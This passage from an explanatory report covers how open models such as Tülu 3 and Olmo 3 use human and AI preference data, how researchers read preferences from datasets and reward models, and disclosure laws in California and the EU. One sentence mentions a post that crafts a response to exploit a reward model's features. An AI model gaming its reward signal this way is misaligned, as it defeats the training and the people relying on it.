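Meta's own post-trained version of the same model is the natural baseline, because Meta relied on human comparisons for Llama 3. The scores below are for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

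| Test | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the development benchmarks | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.1 | 85.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 49.8 | 33.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 88.3 | 76.5 |

A team without Meta's comparisons matched Meta's average, which is impressive. But the 2.1-point lead may be due to chance. When the team repeated its second step with three random seeds, the averages ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, a wider spread than the lead. The gaps in chat and safety are too large to dismiss as random variation. The chat score is still weak evidence about people's preferences because, as with DeepSeek-R1's, models supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

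In one experiment, researchers took the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref and used their own pipeline to generate new responses and AI labels. Models trained on the new versions scored higher than models trained on the originals. Although HelpSteer2 and MultiPref contain human judgments, this does not establish that AI feedback is better than human feedback, because the researchers replaced the responses as well as the labels. The gain may have come from better-written responses. Relabelling the original responses would have been a fairer test of the labels.

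The choice of judge made little difference to the average score, which stayed between 56.6 and 57.3 with five language models as judges. Either the judges agreed on most pairs, or the benchmarks barely measure what they disagreed about. Which explanation is right matters to a developer who wants to know whose idea of honesty the model has learned, but not to one who cares mainly about mathematics.

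### Olmo 3: every stage in the open

Tülu 3 still depended on Meta's base model, whose training text is private. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute removed that dependence in *Olmo 3* by releasing the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

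For Instruct, the team first tried to update Tülu 3's preference method by using GPT-4.1 as the judge and newer models to write the responses. The table shows the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model after training on each kind of preference data.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
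| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model's response over small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 |

Using better, newer models brought no gain at first. The team thinks this was because they all wrote good responses, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. It recovered the gain by deliberately making the rejected responses worse. Outsiders who followed the published Tülu recipe with the best models of 2025 could easily have run into the same problem and mistaken it for a bug in their own code.

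The unjudged pairs are simpler still. For each prompt, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters writes the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected response. No person or model compares the two, so the label records only which model was larger. Ettinger and colleagues built all 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think this way, and say they used preference tuning there to improve reasoning, whereas earlier work had mainly used it to match human values. DPO can train on these pairs just as it does on human comparisons, even though they contain no one's preferences.

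Human judgment still shaped the model through the team's internal "vibe tests", informal checks of how a model answers. Larger models write longer answers, so the preference pairs also taught the model to be wordy. For chat, the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered benchmark scores somewhat, but people in the vibe tests almost always preferred the shorter style. The team also used these tests to help choose the final version. Outsiders can copy the chosen settings, but they can't examine the judgments behind them as they could a set of comparisons.

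Repeating the whole process would also be expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at the rental price the team assumed. Post-training took roughly nine of those days, so repeating only that part from the released base model is much more realistic.

### Does any open model come with its human comparisons?

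Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, writes that as of 2026 there are "no open models with fully open human preference data" that also come with the methods used to collect it. The four releases below offer a partial test of that claim.

| Release | Human comparisons in preference training | Public? | Collection methods public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | None reported | – | – |
| Olmo 3 | None reported | – | – |
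| Nemotron-Cascade | About 46,000, from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | Yes | Mostly; the amount discarded from HelpSteer3 is missing |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | HelpSteer3 and part of an Arena dataset | Yes, but the number used is missing | Partly |

The question doesn't arise for the most open releases because they leave out human comparisons. Nemotron-Cascade comes closest to a counterexample, but whether it counts depends on how strictly one reads "fully". In the slides for *Lecture 8* of the same RLHF course, Lambert says only "very few open models" and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. This wording is easier to defend because four releases can't establish a claim about every open model.

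Nvidia collected the responses in its HelpSteer data from a range of existing models, not from successive versions of the model it was training. Researchers can therefore study how people judged those responses, but they have no recent public data from repeated rounds of collection like Meta's for Llama 3.

### Why a model does not reveal who trained it

Very different groups of annotators can produce exactly the same model, so outsiders cannot reliably infer annotators' preferences from how a finished model behaves. Even if a model tends to write long answers, its annotators may not have preferred them.

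Suppose annotators make 10,000 comparisons between a longer and a shorter answer, and choose the longer one 5,500 times. Every annotator might choose the longer answer 55% of the time. The pool might instead consist of two equal groups, one choosing the longer answer 70% of the time and the other 40%. Or a small minority might strongly dislike long answers.

| Pool of annotators | Longer answer chosen | Score lead in the reward model | Two annotators agree | One annotator repeats the same choice |
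|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 55% | 5,500 | +0.20 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Half at 70%, half at 40% | 5,500 | +0.20 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 90% of people at 60%, 10% at 10% | 5,500 | +0.20 | 50.5% | 55% |

If length is the only thing the reward model can use, its average loss depends only on the overall share of choices:

loss = −0.55 log sigmoid(d) − 0.45 log sigmoid(−d),

where d is the score lead of the longer answer. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) = 0.55, which gives d = log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Nothing in the formula refers to the annotators, so all three pools produce the same reward model and push the language model equally hard towards long answers. DPO has the same blind spot because it learns from the same records.

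Publishing the agreement rate would not distinguish the rows, because in a large team the chance that two randomly chosen annotators agree is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, in every row. Asking people to judge the same pair twice would show whether a pool is divided, provided that they choose afresh each time, but it would not distinguish the two divided pools in this example. Telling those two apart requires counting each annotator's choices separately, which can be done with anonymous identifiers.

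If everyone is at 55%, hardly anyone will mind a slightly longer or shorter answer, but if the pool is split, a single policy on length will disappoint many people. In real data, groups that differ in taste may also write different prompts, and a model could learn to treat those prompts differently. These differences might hint at a split, but they would not show how large each group was.

### Reading preferences out of a dataset

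With the comparisons in hand, researchers can learn much more. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, built a method for finding out what a dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for. They applied it to seven public datasets, including Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, votes from Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment and Tülu 3's preference pairs. The method has three steps:

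1. It turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using a few of 32 learned features, on average four.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions fail the check.
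3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The first two steps, which don't use the annotators' choices, show which preferences a dataset could reveal. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. But on questions about abortion or religion, the responses in PRISM differed mostly in whether the model engaged with the subject, while those in Community Alignment differed more in the content of the advice.

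Human preferences often conflicted across datasets. In Anthropic's data, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests did 14 percentage points worse. On Arena, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in Anthropic's data. A developer who mixes these datasets trains on opposing standards, and a report that gives only their names and sizes would not reveal the conflict.

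Community Alignment also provides a real case of the split-pool problem. Overall, its annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. They could distinguish this minority from noise because the dataset includes annotator identifiers.

The descriptions capture a good part of what annotators responded to. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model whose workings people can't interpret. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of the cases tested, the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

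In the strongest result, the researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the altered data chose correctly on 46.2% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Random guessing would score 25%. The experiment shows that a specific set of human choices had made the reward model unsafe, which a pattern in the data alone could not show. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can run the same test on those companies' data.

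The method finds features that correlate with annotators' choices, but these may not be the reasons for the choices. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because their features probably can't detect correctness, so the results don't cover mathematics or coding.

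*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), by Findeis and colleagues, uses a language model to propose written principles that would explain the choices in a dataset, then uses AI annotators to test how well the principles account for those choices. The resulting list is easy to read and can point to annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences and detected the votes against refusals on Arena that the principles missed. Because they were testing their own method, an independent comparison would be useful.

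### Reading preferences out of a model

Other researchers start from a reward model instead of the data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian and colleagues looked for the words that scored highest as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how well results from such an artificial prompt apply to ordinary use. A LessWrong post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, finds features in a 7-billion-parameter reward model that raise or lower its score, and uses them to write a response that exploits the model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) aims to express a preference model's inferences in language that people can edit.

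These methods can show what a reward model scores highly, which is useful for finding faults before training. They can't show whether a preference came from most annotators, a vocal minority, the instructions or a filter. They also require access to the reward model, but customers of a closed system see only the language model's answers.

Openly released intermediate versions of a model help answer the narrower question of which training stage produced a behaviour. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between risky options, compared Olmo 3 after imitation training, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning. It found no systematic change from either of the last two stages, so Olmo's preference data are unlikely to explain how it makes these choices. The same test on a closed model would require intermediate versions that developers normally don't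 release.

### Are similar results good enough?

Tülu 3 is good evidence that outsiders can reach similar average benchmark scores without a developer's preference comparisons, so a developer might reply that outsiders don't need them. For a team that wants to build a capable open model, not having the comparisons is inconvenient but doesn't prevent the work.

But models with similar average scores can have different strengths. In the Olmo 3 experiment, the model trained on judged pairs averaged 57.4 and the one trained on unjudged pairs averaged 57.6. Yet the unjudged pairs produced a score 6.5 points higher in mathematics, while the judged pairs produced one 3.7 points higher in following precise instructions. A matching average is therefore weak evidence that an outsider has recovered an unknown recipe.

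The new pipelines are also not fully independent of the original data. Tülu 3 learned from GPT-4o's ratings, and Olmo 3 from GPT-4.1's judgments and Qwen's answers. The companies behind GPT and Qwen had post-trained those models on unreleased data, which may include human comparisons. The Tülu team published every pair but could not say whose standards the ratings reflect.

A rebuilt pipeline can't be used to hold a developer to its stated aims. Lambert points out in the lecture that outsiders can't check whether a company's model reflects the instructions it gave to annotators, because the data linking the two aren't public. A substitute dataset would only show what another team's model learned from different judgments.

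Meta could test the reply directly by training the Llama 3.1 base model twice, once on its own human comparisons and once on Tülu 3's pairs, with everything else kept the same. People from several countries would then compare the two models' answers. Outsiders have the base model and the Tülu 3 pairs, so they can already do the second training run.

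## Why do developers withhold the details, and can the law make them publish?

Only Meta can do the first run, because it keeps its comparisons private. Companies give several reasons for this kind of secrecy, and many also withhold simpler facts, such as how many comparisons they used.

### Competition

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all cited competition as a reason for withholding details. In Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic, from the 2025 index, the answer recorded for 11 of the first 18 indicators is that the information is proprietary and that Anthropic withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Those 11 cover subjects as different as who supplies human-generated data, what the synthetic data are for, how large the training data are and which languages they contain.

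Developers have a good commercial reason to withhold some details of their preference data. Comparisons are expensive, and a rival that knew how a developer divided its comparisons between coding, mathematics and conversation could copy the mix without paying for the experiments behind it. Published details help other developers. Tülu 3, for example, bases its pipeline partly on other companies' reports.

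Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold other details. A rival could do little with annotators' hourly wage or the countries where they live. Developers could protect more sensitive figures by rounding them. The index requires the size of the training data to only one significant figure, so Meta could have met that standard by reporting its 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 as 1 million. Delaying publication would also help, because a training recipe probably loses much of its commercial value once the company has replaced the model.

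IBM's result in the index suggests that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do. IBM missed only five of the 100 indicators, so it must have satisfied at least 15 of the 20 on data. But it sells mainly to businesses, which may prefer a supplier that documents its data, so its example doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic would lose nothing by disclosing as much.

Anthropic adds that naming the sources of its licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". That is true, since a company can describe bad practices accurately, but outsiders need the description to judge the practices.

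### Contracts, privacy and lawsuits

A contract with a data supplier can bar a developer from revealing its terms. In the index, a company can earn the point on payments for licensed data by stating that its contracts forbid disclosure. Stanford CRFM did not give Anthropic the point because Anthropic had cited competition instead of a contract. Developers also have some control over what their contracts forbid. Anthropic has its own standard agreement for companies that provide services to it, so it could presumably reserve the right to publish the number of comparisons it bought or the instructions it wrote for annotators.

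Annotators' privacy is a good reason to withhold some records. If only two people compared answers in Basque, a table of ages by language could identify them. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing ranges instead of exact values, which Bender and Friedman accept, and OpenAI published a profile of InstructGPT annotators that covered just 19 people. Privacy is no reason to withhold the total number of comparisons, the rating scale or the rate of agreement.

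Disclosure can also give evidence to people who want to sue. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California legislators that they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), Gray pointed to OpenAI's growing cooperation with copyright holders. OpenAI probably also wanted to limit its legal risk, since The New York Times is suing the company.

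Copyright should be a smaller worry for preference comparisons than for web text, because models write most of the responses. Still, Tülu 3 left out the HelpSteer2 dataset because of doubts about the rights to its prompts. But a copyright holder would have little use for the number of comparisons, the rating scale or the agreement rate.

### What California's AB 2013 requires

None of these reasons exempts a developer from AB 2013, a California law that has required developers to publish documentation of their training data since January 1, 2026. Under Civil Code section 3111, a developer must post this documentation on its website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The rule covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022.

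Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. Anyone who substantially modifies an AI system for public use also counts as a developer, so the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether the law covers them. A start-up that trained an open model on a few thousand purchased comparisons and offered it to Californians would probably have to publish its own summary.

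Whether the law covers preference data depends largely on whether it covers data used for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Fine-tuning can make an update "substantial" and so trigger a new disclosure, and it would be odd if that disclosure could leave out the data used. Anthropic seems to read the law the same way, since its disclosure lists human preference data.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern safety frameworks and incident reports, so they don't make up for the missing penalty.

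For each of the twelve topics the law lists, the table shows what a detailed answer could reveal about comparisons and what OpenAI wrote in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Topic | What it could reveal about comparisons | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Which vendors or users supplied them | Public data, third parties, users, "human trainers and researchers" |
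| How the data serve the system's purpose | That they teach the model which responses people prefer | They help systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | How many comparisons the developer used | "Trillions of tokens" in total |
| Types of data | That the records are choices between responses | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property | Whether prompts contain protected text | Some data may be under copyright; some are in the public domain |
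| Purchase or licence | Whether the developer bought them | Some data come through partnerships |
| Personal information | Whether prompts identify people | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Probably little | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, with the purpose | Whether the developer removed ties or annotators | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
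| Collection period | Whether the comparisons are older than the model | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | How long the developer has trained on them | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Whether models wrote responses or gave labels | Yes |

### What the companies published

OpenAI covers all twelve topics, for all its systems together, in fewer than 300 words. It doesn't mention comparisons, ratings or feedback. The closest it comes is the phrase about users, trainers and researchers that OpenAI cut from the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI was already training on comparisons of summaries in 2020, so the date it gives for first use presumably refers only to systems released since 2022, which are the ones the law covers.

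Anthropic is more specific about preference data. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the company's disclosure lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Anthropic also writes that it continually collects data from labeling services. But it gives only one size for everything, "billions of tokens" of text, images and other media, so readers can't tell how much human preference data there is.

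Johnston's essay is mostly a criticism of this document. The AI detector Pangram classified the whole document as AI-generated, and the PDF's title still contains the word "DRAFT". Johnston treats the detector's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as a 99.99% chance that AI wrote the text, but that chance also depends on how likely AI authorship was before the test. In any case, whether a person or a model wrote a disclosure doesn't determine whether it is accurate or informative.

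The criticism of the content is stronger:

- Johnston argues that "billions" understates the number of tokens by several orders of magnitude.
- Anthropic refers readers to its system cards for the dates when it collected public data, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model, doesn't give them.
- Neither document gives the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets.
- On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic says only that its data may include some, to the extent that its sources do.

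Johnston anticipates Anthropic's possible defence that the statute requires only a "high-level summary". Johnston accepts that companies have competitive reasons to be vague and leaves the exact legal line to courts and regulators, but still concludes that Anthropic fell short of the minimum. Johnston also calls Anthropic's disclosure the longest of those compared in the essay and, on many measures, the most detailed, ahead of OpenAI's and xAI's.

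A later document supports part of the complaint. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, dated July 23, 2026, Anthropic ticks the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. "Billions" is therefore literally true, but most readers would picture a far smaller dataset. Anthropic also mentions "acquired physical texts" in the summary. Johnston had complained that the California disclosure left out the books Anthropic bought and scanned.

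xAI's disclosure also stays with broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties, according to Popular AI. If Goodwin is right that many other developers were waiting for the first disclosures before writing their own, this level of detail could become the norm.

A company may describe human feedback more clearly in a document written for another purpose. In a notice about personal data in model training, Anthropic explains that a model generates several responses to a prompt and that human reviewers then evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. None of its system cards describes the annotators' task this fully. However, Anthropic does not say in the notice whether reviewers rank or score the responses, or which of the four criteria takes priority when they conflict.

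### xAI v. Bonta

xAI is also trying to have AB 2013 struck down. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its case combines several claims:

- **Trade secrets.** Training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in the words of the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Forcing a company to reveal them without compensation would be an unconstitutional taking of property.
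- **Free speech.** The law compels xAI to speak about how it builds its Grok models. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it.
- **Vagueness.** The statute doesn't make clear how much detail a developer must give.

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. On the early evidence, he considered the disclosures commercial speech, which receives less protection, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal also criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

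xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued there that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California answered that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), because they help consumers choose between models. The state's lawyers added that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

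Outside groups supported the state. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, argued in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. The advocacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) pointed out that xAI had already complied without apparent harm. But xAI's summary is very general, which weakens this evidence. Publishing broad categories may be harmless even if publishing the number of comparisons in each subject would be harmful.

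A law that requires less disclosure is easier to defend but reveals less about preference data. If California wins because its law requires only high-level summaries, the ruling would not settle whether the state could demand a count of comparisons or the instructions behind them. At the November 18 hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends.

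*9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared skeptical of xAI at that hearing and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled as of November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case, so a ruling would not settle the constitutional claims. Developers must comply in the meantime.

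According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the November 9 climate decision let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the electricity they buy. But the court found that requiring companies to report emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, or climate-related financial risks, probably violates the First Amendment.

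The same distinction could matter for annotators. A law that made developers disclose what a vendor pays people in another country might face a harder test than one that made them disclose the number of comparisons in a model's training data, because the pay is a fact about the developer's supply chain rather than its own product. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose pay, so this case won't decide the question. Legal experts quoted by Transformer in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling could undermine other AI disclosure laws across the country.

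### What the EU requires

The EU's written rules go further than California's. Article 53 of its AI Act requires the public summaries that OpenAI, Google and Meta have filled in. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training and expressly includes alignment and fine-tuning, so it covers preference data.

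The Commission's template separates human judgments from those of models. Its examples of "other sources of data" include datasets labelled by people whom the developer commissioned and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". AI feedback belongs under synthetic data. A developer that uses both human and AI feedback should therefore report them in different places, which AB 2013 does not require.

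But the template doesn't require developers to report how much human-labelled data they use. A developer that obtains a ready-made private dataset from another company has to name it only if the dataset's use is already public knowledge. The questions about data processing concern copyright opt-outs and illegal content, so a developer can complete the form without explaining how it filtered comparisons for quality. The Commission limited these requirements deliberately, to protect trade secrets about how developers curate data and train models.

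Companies don't always use the field meant for human judgments. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its descriptions of both text and images, but under "other sources" it mentions only physical texts. Readers therefore can't tell from the summary whether people or models expressed the preferences. Anthropic does say that it may train on conversations that users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.

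Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) includes, under "other sources", datasets that Google acquires or generates in its business, "or directly from its workforce". That might include comparisons by employees, but it could equally mean documents they wrote. The same summary covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven named models built on it, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Google could have trained each of them on different comparisons without changing the summary's wording.

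OpenAI went further and declared that its summary for GPT-6 Astra applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The summary covers data up to August 6, 2026. If OpenAI collects new comparisons for each release, as Meta did for Llama 2, the summary is supposed to describe data that did not exist when OpenAI wrote it. The Commission expects developers to update a summary every six months when further training changes its content, or sooner if the change is significant.

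The AI Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, which developers must give on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists the required contents, including the number of data points, where they came from, and how the developer selected and filtered them. These requirements are broad enough to cover preference comparisons. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, includes a standard form for this information.

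Companies do not have to publish the documentation or the completed form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) observe in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that companies can meet most of the Act's requirements through confidential documents. The AI Office could therefore find out how many comparisons were used to train Claude or GPT-6 Astra, while researchers and users could not.

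### Has enforcement made a difference?

The duty to publish summaries began on August 2, 2025, for new models, but the AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. A company can now be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

Researchers found many more summaries as enforcement approached and began.

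| Date | Summaries found |
|---|---|
| January 12, 2026 | 5 |
| August 7, 2026 | 39 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 |

The first number comes from Blankvoort and colleagues, the second from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the third from the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Some of the growth must come from new models and better searching, but the timing of Google's first summary suggests that the threat of fines also mattered. The Commission expects a summary by the day a model goes on sale. Gemini 3 Pro entered the EU market in November 2025, but its summary is dated July 2, 2026, a month before enforcement began.

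The lab also lists 46 models whose summaries it could not find, though it thinks the law requires them. Four belong to IBM's Granite family, even though IBM answered almost every question in a voluntary index. IBM may have missed the legal requirement, or it may have published the summaries where the lab did not find them. According to press reports the lab cites, the AI Office is investigating compliance.

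Developers have published summaries without giving much detail. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. The top marks went to models from smaller developers such as the French company Pleias, so it is possible to give good answers on the form.

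These grades are a poor measure of what companies disclose about preference data, though. Of the method's 242 checks, 46 concern crawled data and only 28 cover synthetic data and "other sources" combined. A company could raise its grade by listing the websites it crawled without disclosing anything more about its annotators.

### Would the required facts be enough?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines why data disclosure rules often fail to achieve their aims. It describes gaps between the purpose of a rule and the facts it requires, between those facts and any means of checking them, and between publication and a real change in behaviour. All three gaps appear with preference data.

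The table compares the two public disclosure laws with the twelve items of a full account.

| Item | AB 2013 | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | Number of data points, with ranges allowed | Total size of each type of content, in three broad ranges |
| Origin of the prompts | Sources or owners of the datasets | Whether user data went into training, and from which products |
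| Models that wrote the responses | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Names of the models that produced synthetic data, if they are on the market |
| Rating scale | At most, the type of data | Not required |
| Filtering | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Only for copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
| Recruitment | Perhaps a vendor's name, if it counts as a source or owner | Perhaps part of the description of human-labelled data |
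| Location of annotators | Not required | At most, demographic features of the data, where relevant and readily available |
| Share of labels given by AI | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Only whether the developer used synthetic data, including AI feedback |
| Instructions, agreement, number of annotators, pay | Not required | Not required |

The disclosures these laws require are most complete for features that comparisons share with other training data, such as size and source. The laws mostly omit details specific to human judgments, such as the question people answered and how often they agreed. This fits the laws' purposes, since the Commission's notice gives priority to the rights of copyright holders and people's control over their personal data, and neither depends on an annotator's instructions. Shen and colleagues list details of vendors, contracts and data workers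 among possible disclosures, but connect none of them to an existing law.

The notice also lists aims that would require more disclosure. It says that summaries may help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, and help researchers evaluate its limitations. The diversity of comparison data depends heavily on who the annotators were. A company that wanted to use a model in Portugal would learn from the EU summary that the model's data includes text in European languages, but not whether any Portuguese speaker had judged the model's answers.

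Checking the facts is harder still. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can query a model to find out whether its developer reported data workers' pay accurately. Similarly, a chatbot's answers would not reveal whether a company that claimed 2 million human comparisons had used only 200,000. Complaints may have to come from workers or vendors who know that a statement is false. An auditor with access to the company's records could also compare the claimed number with vendors' invoices. The AI Office can verify whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but a vague sentence about preference data leaves it little to verify.

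Even accurate disclosures may change nothing. Shen and colleagues cite research that most people neither understand nor use the mass of information that mandatory disclosures give them. This probably applies to preference data too, since few customers would choose a chatbot by how often its annotators agreed. Researchers, regulators, journalists and the annotators themselves are more likely to read such details. They could put pressure on a developer whose pay or instructions compared badly with a rival's, but only if both developers had published them.

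Access to some of the data would answer questions that summaries can't. The paper distinguishes descriptions from three kinds of access: asking whether a particular item is in the data, seeing a subset, and seeing everything. For comparisons, a subset may be enough for many purposes. With a random sample of 1,000 records, each marked with the source of its label, an outsider could estimate the share of AI labels to within about 3 percentage points, whether the full dataset had 100,000 records or 10 million. The sample would also show the rating scale and some of the qualities that raters preferred. Someone other than the developer would have to draw the sample, because the developer could leave out the comparisons it least wanted to explain.
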